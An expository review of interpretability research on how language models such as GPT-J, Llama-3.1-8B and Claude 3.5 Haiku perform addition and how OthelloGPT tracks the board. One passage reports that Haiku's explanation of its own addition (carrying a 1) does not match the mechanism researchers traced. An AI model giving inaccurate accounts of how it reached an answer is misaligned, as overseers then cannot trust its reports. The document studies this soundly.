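Parts of ordinary addition wrap round, even though the full sum doesn't. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and it wraps round at 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models use this property to add by a form of the Clock.

They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and Llama-3.1-8B, an updated version of the smaller Llama 3. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A short instruction before each sum improved accuracy considerably, and with it GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98%. Most of the detailed results concern GPT-J, because its feed-forward layers have a simpler design, whereas Nikankin and colleagues looked most closely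 at a different model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into repeating waves, showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. There was also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay in roughly a straight line. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, so they modelled the vector for a number *a* as a helix with several circles:

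**h**ₐ = *C* **B**(*a*)

**B**(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

**B**(*a*) is a list of nine numbers: *a* itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. *C* is a table of coefficients, fitted to the model's activations, that turns the list into a vector in the residual stream. The spectrum contained many waves with long periods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the one with a period of 100 for its size and because people write numbers in base 10.

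A formula can describe activations well without capturing anything the model uses. To test whether the model uses what the helix captures, the paper patched the helix's approximation of the activation for a sum's first number into a sum with a different first number, then measured how much the logit of the original sum's answer rose. For comparison, it also patched in the actual activation and a summary of it by nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives each method's best result across the layers of GPT-J.

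| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of *a* on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered about 86% of the effect of the actual activation, compared with 73% for the principal components. It did better even though it has to follow a formula, while the principal components can take any direction that fits the data. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, but it had no effect when the researchers fitted it to the numbers in a shuffled order. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

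The last three rows are less favourable. Solving *x* − *a* = 0 only requires the model to repeat *a*, yet the helix recovers only about two-thirds of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that GPT-J must store something else about each number. They claim only that the model uses the helix for addition.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, adds in four steps:

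1. It represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for *a* + *b*, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

The attention heads fit this outline reasonably well. Patching 20 of the 448 heads recovers 84% of the effect of patching them all. Of those 20, eleven mainly carry the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, five mainly add the helix for *a* + *b* to the output, and four do both.

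The MLPs do most of the computation. The helix for *a* + *b* describes the residual stream at the last token so well that, at some layers, its nine parameters outperform 27 principal components in the patching test. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLPs' outputs increasingly resemble this helix, and most of their effect on the answer passes through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the resemblance weakens and the MLPs affect the logits more directly.

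The researchers then looked at individual neurons. When they kept the most important 1% (4,587 neurons) and set the others to their average activations, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of straight lines and cosine waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, using the same four periods. Substituting the modelled inputs for the real ones preserved about 75% of the performance. As the four steps predict, the inputs depended mainly on *a* and *b* separately in layers 14 to 18, and mainly on *a* + *b* in later layers.

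The angle-adding procedure is also better evidence of ordered steps than the heuristic neurons alone, because its later neurons depend on the position of *a* + *b*, which earlier neurons must compute first.

### 27 + 38 on four circles

The sum 27 + 38 shows how the procedure could work. Each circle handles its own small addition problem:

| Period | 27 | 38 | Sum of angles | Position of the answer |
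|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (180°) | 0 (0°) | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 2 (144°) | 3 (216°) | 360° | 0 |
| 10 | 7 (252°) | 8 (288°) | 540° | 5 |
| 100 | 27 (97.2°) | 38 (136.8°) | 234° | 65 |

The circle with a period of 100 would be enough to identify sums below 100 if the model could read it exactly, but adjacent numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. Suppose the model can use it only to narrow the answer to between 61 and 69. The circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, 5, so the answer must be 65. The straight-line part of the helix gives a rough size, which can separate 65 from 165 even though each of the four circles puts them at the same point.

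Nothing in this procedure corresponds to carrying. The last digit and the rough size come from separate calculations, and neither needs the other's result.

Adding the scores from the four circles shows which mistakes such a model should make. In this example, each circle scores a candidate *c* by the cosine of its angular distance from the correct answer, and all four circles count equally (an invented simplification). The scores are as follows.

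| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 66 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 70 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The wrong answers with the highest totals are 75 and 55, which have the same total. The neighbouring number 66 has a much lower total because it has the wrong parity.

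When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is usually off by exactly 10. It is 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model was failing to carry. If it were, answers that are 10 too small should occur mostly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no statistically significant tendency of this kind. They suggest instead that the model goes wrong in turning the helix into logits. The logits for most sums rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the answer also get high scores. The logits also tend to slope downwards as the candidates get larger, which would explain why answers that are too small are more common.

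This is the kind of error analysis that Marr recommended, and it counts against a column procedure with a faulty carry. But it doesn't distinguish the Clock from other methods that find the last digit and the rough size separately, such as a set of heuristics for last digits and ranges, because all of them would tend to make the same mistakes.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model might use circles when adding along a straight line seems simpler. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and tried adding positions along it. The line fit very closely (*R*² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of the sums with answers below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Small errors in position are enough to change the answer on a line, but the short-period circles can correct them. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this result as preliminary.

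### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark's central claim is that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*. They could show what goes into these layers and what comes out, but not how the layers compute the result. They suspect that the model uses the cosine and sine identities, but couldn't isolate that calculation.

This leaves the name "Clock" uncertain, because a Pizza-like method or a large collection of unrelated rules could also produce a helix for the sum. The corresponding step is far from obvious even in small Pizza networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, who found that the MLP in these networks doubles the angle by a form of numerical integration, adding many small contributions to approximate a smooth curve.

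The results are also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. Its representation of the first number fits a helix well, but the helix for *a* + *b* explains less of what happens at the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified procedure, perhaps because its MLPs are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two quantities. In a shorter account of the work, Kantamneni thinks language models probably combine several algorithms. The paper's title therefore overstates its findings, which support a sequence of intermediate results in GPT-J but don't explain the key operation.

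### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. A natural guess is that the model moves halfway round a circle with a period of 12, from August to February.

The model's errors suggest that it doesn't work by moving round a circle of months. If August is month 8, six months later is 8 + 6 = 14, which runs past the end of the year. The model answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger total. Since a circle has no end, moving round it should be equally easy in both cases.

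Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the calculation. This method finds, through training, a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one variable, such as the starting month. The directions pass the test if swapping their contents between two prompts changes the answer as a simple causal model predicts. For instance, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. A simple model that correctly predicts the effects of such interventions is called a causal abstraction of the network.

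Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month had the predicted effect in 93% of test pairs, and swapping the number of months did so in 97.5%. Just after that MLP, the starting month was no longer separately available, but swapping the answer succeeded 85% of the time. The pattern was similar for weekdays and hours. The circle of months didn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the two inputs had been combined.

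If the model works out 14 first, its state after layer 18 should be interchangeable with its state during "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions:

- They patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into prompts about months, where the predicted answer is February. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. For all three kinds of question, it was at least 40%.
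- They patched activations from "six months after August" into ordinary sums, where the predicted answer is 14. The model gave the predicted total in more than 60% of cases, counting cases in which it answered 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month.

Patching into sums also produced different numbers for totals that mean the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March. Both totals would have the same position on a circle of twelve months. When the model had answered a month question incorrectly, patching still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could have 30 available internally and still fail to convert it to June.

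This is strong evidence that the model uses an ordered method with at least two steps, first adding and then converting the total into a month. The swaps used activations that the model produces naturally, and the hypothesis predicted their results in advance. The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. The predictions worked only if Monday counted as 5, which the researchers decided after seeing the results, and another of their experiments worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also didn't study how it turns 14 into February.

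### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output vectors lay mostly within the directions that carry the answer to an addition problem. They chose the cut-off by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer.

The neurons form separate groups, each of which responds to the sum with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 and writes to a circle with the same period. To test the 28 neurons' importance, the researchers set them to zero, and then set all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead. The figures for months and weekdays cover questions that add up to one full cycle.

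| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |

Removing more than 99% of the layer does far less damage than removing these 28 neurons. But they aren't a complete circuit for addition, because both tests left the other layers intact. Most of the additional errors in the last column occurred when both numbers were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

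The gated design of Llama's MLPs helps explain how these neurons might add. Each neuron computes two values from the residual stream, passes one through a fixed curve, and multiplies the two. In 17 of the 28 neurons for the questions about time, one value depended mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. One neuron in the group with a period of 5 had a high first value when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and a high second value when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1 on division by 5. "Six hours after 15:00" meets both conditions, and the total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

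The cosine and sine identities use products of this kind, with one factor from each number. GPT-J's simpler neurons have no such multiplication built in. Gating may therefore make angle addition easier for Llama, although Kantamneni and Tegmark had suggested it as a reason Llama might add differently. But Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons compute the identities exactly. In ordinary sums, each of the 28 neurons took both of its values from a mixture of the two numbers. The two numbers were also harder to separate before layer 18, with swaps succeeding in only 62% to 64% of cases.

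The combined output of each group of neurons points roughly towards the right remainder on a circle, though no single neuron produces a position on its own. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 each pointed to the position of 22 on their own circle. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, its account of the same study, Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, compares this to a residue number system, which represents numbers by their remainders.

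The short periods seem to help separate the correct answer from nearby numbers, as they do for 27 + 38. Two of the neurons respond to whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers removed only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to the numbers next to it, which have the opposite parity.

Finally, Feucht and colleagues tried to control the answer by changing positions on the circles. They trained probes to find the circles in ordinary addition problems, then used those probes on questions about time. For "four months after March", where the total is 7, they changed the position on every circle to the one for 6, which should change the answer to June.

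This worked on average, but only after they had enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Even then, it mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". The experiment shows that later layers can use these circles to choose a month, but not that the circles determine the answer at their natural size. Other information in the residual stream may normally contribute too. Goodfire calls the account compelling but, for this reason, incomplete.

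### When circles indicate a shared method

Researchers have found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many language models. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these periodic patterns alone are poor evidence that the models all add in the same way.

They found peaks at these periods in the number representations of every system they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model, and older word embeddings that represent each word by a single fixed vector. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model and no method of addition.

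A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division from its vector. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of text. They then probed for the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer. They did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer.

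The discrepancy arises because a peak at period 10 reflects only the average positions of ten groups of numbers, one for each last digit. The averages can be far apart even when the numbers within each group are so scattered that the groups overlap. A probe works only if the groups are separable, and presumably a later layer can use the last digit only under the same condition.

When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the transformer's peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The model therefore had to learn from the words and other numbers around each number to form separable groups.

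Even separable groups show only that the information is available. Fu and colleagues studied how networks represent numbers, not how they add them, and a model could encode the last digit without using it in a sum. Patching and ablation test whether the model uses the information. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results are therefore stronger evidence than the peaks that led them to the helix. Similarly, the swaps between "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August" are better evidence of a shared method than the circles common to both.

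Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, and found that they don't always learn circles. When the numbers have up to nine digits, the model has to produce the answer in three-digit chunks, each of which wraps round at 1,000. These networks consistently learned separable groups for periods of 2, 5 and 10. When each number fits in one token, nothing wraps round. In that case the representations varied with the training method and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance.

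The studies of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama all used single-token sums, so those sums alone don't explain why the models have circles. The models probably learned the circles from ordinary text and longer numbers, and could then have learned different ways of using them. Feucht and colleagues therefore don't claim that the mechanism they found in Llama-3.1-8B exists in other models.

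## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Nikankin and colleagues had started from neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark from the way models represent numbers. The Anthropic researchers instead described Haiku's computations in terms of features that a second network had learned from Haiku's activations, and drew graphs of which features drive which. Haiku got every two-digit sum in the tests right, so there were no errors to learn from, as there were with GPT-J.

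### Replacing neurons with learned features

Superposition makes a diagram of neurons hard to read, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, uses a cross-layer transcoder instead. This is a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers from the model's residual stream. Training also penalises having many of the transcoder's units, called features, active at once, in the hope that each active feature will stand for something a person can name. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.

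Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, and **d**ᵢ(*ℓ*) is the vector it writes at layer *ℓ*, the transcoder's version of that layer's output is

**ŷ**(*ℓ*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ**d**ᵢ(*ℓ*),

where the sum covers all features that read from layer *ℓ* or earlier. An ordinary MLP layer adds up its neurons in the same way, but here most of the terms are zero.

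To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers replace the neurons with features and hold the attention patterns and rescaling steps at the values they had on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. An earlier feature *s* contributes *a*ₛ*w* to a later feature *t*, where *w* is the strength of their connection, and each sizeable contribution becomes an arrow. Software removes the minor features and arrows, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. People then manually group features with similar roles.

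Researchers label most features by looking at the texts in which the features are active. Addition allowed a stricter check, because the researchers could record each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these sums, a feature for totals near 92 forms a diagonal band. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 forms a lattice of separate points. Ameisen and colleagues had at first used only text examples and mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5.

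### Two paths to 95

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. The numbers in the first row are approximate.

| Path | Feature for an input | Lookup feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

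The paths feed into features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

The rough estimate is 3 too low, but it still leads to the right answer because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the closest one to 92. Any estimate that is off by less than 5 would give the same answer. As in the angle-adding account, the model does not have to carry a digit.

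The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, adds them, and becomes active above some threshold. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is its total input, then

*p*(1, 4) + *p*(2, 3) = *p*(1, 3) + *p*(2, 4),

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and couldn't stand for "the sum is 5". A feature for "6 + 9" is possible in one step, because it only has to detect two conditions at once. Features for sums ending in 5 can then collect the results from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other such pairs.

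The rules therefore have an order, since the lookups must come before the features for the sum, so Ameisen and colleagues propose replacing the "bag of heuristics" with a "graph of heuristics". The argument applies to units that add their inputs before a threshold, as the transcoder's features do, but not to the gated neurons in Llama, which multiply two values.

A graph for one sum could be a special case, so the researchers also examined the connections among 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition in a smaller, 18-layer research model. They found the same arrangement of inputs, lookups and sums. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the very last layers.

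### Testing the paths

The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by altering the features' contributions inside Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value:

- Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the rest of the last-digit path. The features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact.
- Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakened the rough-size path and left the last-digit path alone.
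- Suppressing the "6 + 9" lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as we would expect if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

The answer 98 also doesn't rule out carrying. A column procedure that read both last digits as 9 would write 8, carry 1 and reach 98 as well. The better evidence against carrying is that the rough-size features kept working when the last-digit path was suppressed, whereas a column procedure needs the last digits before it can finish the tens. A sharper test would replace "6 + 9" with "1 + 1", which needs no carry. A column procedure would then give 82, while two separate paths should give 92.

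Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments was inevitable because the researchers fixed the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same arithmetic that produced the graph's arrow between them. Only effects past that layer, especially on the answer, could have contradicted the graph. The researchers also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

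### Addition in texts that are not sums

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 + 9" lookup feature was active in many texts with no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. A new observation began at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict its end, at minute 45. Another was a table in which costs rose by about $9,000 per row, from $26,880 to a number beginning with 35.

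The most surprising case was a list of academic references, where the feature was active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contained five features that also appear in ordinary sums. They combined with features for journals that began around 1960 and for journals that began in a year ending in 0.

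To test whether the lookup affected the prediction, the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. This is good evidence that the feature does the same job in citations and in arithmetic problems, and that Haiku's addition isn't tied to the wording of those problems. The researchers don't know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

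A lookup can also supply an intermediate result. Haiku correctly continues "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The "4 + 5" features directly promote the answer 9, but they also feed features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second route. The result of one rule is therefore the input to another, which could not happen if every rule only promoted final answers.

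### The model's own explanation

The researchers asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers drew a graph of how Haiku produced 95 in this conversation, and found the same input, lookup and sum features as before.

The explanation is right that the model combines a 6 with a 9. But the lookup in the graph yields only "ends in 5", with no 1 to carry. The tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, which the explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions.

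This single exchange doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong. The graph is also incomplete, so it is stronger evidence that the model has a rough-size path than that it doesn't carry. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's explanation of its own method.

### Counting rules by neuron and by feature

The graph for 36 + 59 and the inventory of neurons in Llama 3 contain similar rules about ranges and last digits, but they break the computation into different units. The choice of unit matters because of superposition. A layer with only four neurons, A, B, C and D, could hold six rules if each rule activated a different pair (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD). Each neuron would then be active for three rules.

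If only one rule applies at a time, the active pair of neurons identifies it. But if AB and CD apply together, all four neurons are active, just as they are when AC and BD apply together.

This layer has four neurons, but its features correspond to six rules. Each neuron's activation map overlays three patterns, and a classifier might give the neuron three labels, one or none, depending on how strong each pattern is. Removing neuron A would damage three rules without fully removing any of them, so ablating individual neurons would not show clearly what each rule does.

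We don't have the list of rules for real models in advance. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons for each operation, and Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 addition features in their 18-layer model. These totals are close by coincidence, because the models, the range of numbers and the selection criteria were all different. When people group the features, they reduce the graph for 36 + 59 to a small diagram.

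The number of learned features also depends on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but every candidate was active on only some. Larger transcoders produced even more specialised features, a problem known as feature splitting. A count of Haiku's rules could therefore rise when researchers train a larger transcoder, even though Haiku has not changed.

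Feature absorption causes a different kind of distortion, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. The general feature might then cover "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". The exception would come from how the transcoder divides cases among features, but it would look like part of the model's rule.

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Goodfire and three other organisations, raises the related problem that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving the information in a layer's output, but not for keeping a circle or helix in one piece, so it may represent the shape with many lookup features instead. Each graph also describes only one prompt, and the review compares it to the trace of one run of a program. A graph can show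 how the model adds 57 and 39, but finding a method that works for any two numbers requires comparing many graphs.

Neurons avoid some of these difficulties because they are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. Circuits of neurons may also be smaller than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which was about as many units as a circuit of learned features needed.

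Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because many of them counted the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons, and each coordinate mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about a hundred times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap. However, the task was grammar, and the learned features came from sparse autoencoders, a related tool that reconstructs activations without modelling how a layer turns its input into its output. A small circuit also doesn't mean that each neuron in it follows one rule.

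Percentages are no easier to compare than totals, because they can be percentages of very different numbers of units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 239,616 MLP neurons. When the paper uses learned features instead of neurons, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features receive a nonzero importance score on a given example. One per cent is therefore about 2,400 neurons but only about 107 to 311 of those features.

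The number of heuristics the model uses therefore depends on what counts as one heuristic. The claim that Haiku handles the last digit and the rough size separately is more secure, because the experiments behind it altered whole groups of features and didn't depend on how many features each group contained.

### Errors and a known mechanism

Haiku's transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 22%. The graphs represent this error as error nodes, which have arrows going to later features but none coming in, so nobody can trace where their contents came from. On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. For example, when a user asked for malicious software using scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused the request, but the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

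Adding the errors back makes the graph's output match the model's exactly on the original prompt. Without that correction, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the model in only half of the test cases, which excluded easy predictions. Even with the correction, a feature-based copy can respond differently from the original when researchers disturb it, and the differences grow from layer to layer.

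The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected their published examples from these successes. Two-digit addition is therefore a favourable case, and is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an arbitrary task.

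Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checks circuit tracing on a task that other researchers had already analysed. The task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model and found many that were relevant to the task, but the results were less orderly. One of the most influential features promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was exactly 11. One feature promoted small numbers, which is usually the wrong direction. Another promoted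 even numbers after odd ones, although parity is irrelevant to the task. This same feature was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", just before the second of two contrasting words.

Part of the untidiness may come from Goodfire choosing the features using only the prompt with 1711. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit. But Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think some features are narrow probably because of how sparse transcoders learn to represent computation. If they are right, a comparison that a few neurons make across the whole range of years can become a long list of special cases in the transcoder. The same could happen with addition, so a "6 + 9" feature doesn't prove that Haiku itself stores a separate entry for that pair of digits.

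## How a network trained on Othello tracks the board

Researchers who study arithmetic in language models don't know in advance which intermediate facts a model works out. Board games are easier in this respect because their rules are short and complete, so a simple program can calculate the true position after every move.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A player may place a disc only on an empty square where it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can trap discs in several directions, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

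### Reading the board from a list of moves

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, known as OthelloGPT, to predict Othello moves and described it in *Emergent World Representations*. OthelloGPT has eight layers and 25 million parameters. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only input was the names of the squares in order of play, such as D3 and E3. Random games contain no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, which the input doesn't include.

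Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, while more complex probes got as low as 1.7%, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the gap by showing that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Working out a disc's color from this also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts in the way needed. With labels for player and opponent instead of black and white, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4.

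The result also holds for other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

OthelloGPT also uses the board it represents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited the network's internal board in 1,000 test positions, changing the owner of a disc or emptying its square. The network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the edited board almost perfectly. So at a coarse scale, OthelloGPT first reconstructs the board and then finds the legal moves, although the two stages overlap somewhat. It is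 less clear how the network carries out each stage.

### A rule for three squares

In July 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published an interim study of both stages. Working out whether a square is occupied is fairly simple, because a square outside the centre is occupied if its name has already appeared in the list of moves. Some attention heads in the first layer bring in this information, with one head covering the last move and another the move before it.

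Working out who owns a disc is harder. A working note from the project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one example to neuron 421 in layer 1. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron pushes the internal board towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4. The four squares lie in a line, so the new disc has often trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. All three then belong to whoever played A4, who is now the opponent of the player to move. A neuron in layer 0 blocks neuron 421 when B4 is empty, and attention heads lift the block if B4 was played earlier in the game.

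The rule is sometimes wrong. For example, A4 may have been legal because it captured discs along a diagonal, in which case B4 and C4 may not have flipped. The neuron still pushes them towards "theirs", and later layers have to correct the error. The rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

Lin and colleagues suspect that the network computes the whole board from many local rules like this one. They observed that its estimate of who owns a square often swings back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as we would expect if it were adding up rules that are usually but not always right. But an orderly calculation with provisional results could produce the same swings, and the study traces only one ownership rule in full.

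### Patterns that make a move legal

The evidence is broader for the second stage. A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs is followed by one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 such patterns. A corner has 18 of them, with six possible lengths in each of three directions.

Researchers treated each neuron as a test for patterns, positive whenever its activation exceeded a threshold, and scored it by F1, which is close to 1 only if a test catches nearly all the true cases and gives few false alarms. On 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.9 and counting all neurons raised coverage to 90.6%.

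The first of these figures probably understates the coverage. Adding up the lengths and directions for all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036 patterns, but 76 of them are for the four centre squares, which are never empty. Without those 76, coverage would be about 81%.

When Lin and colleagues ablated individual pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, compared with an average change of 0.03% for other squares. The probability fell as expected, but the effect was small, perhaps because several neurons can respond to one pattern and a move may be legal in more than one direction.

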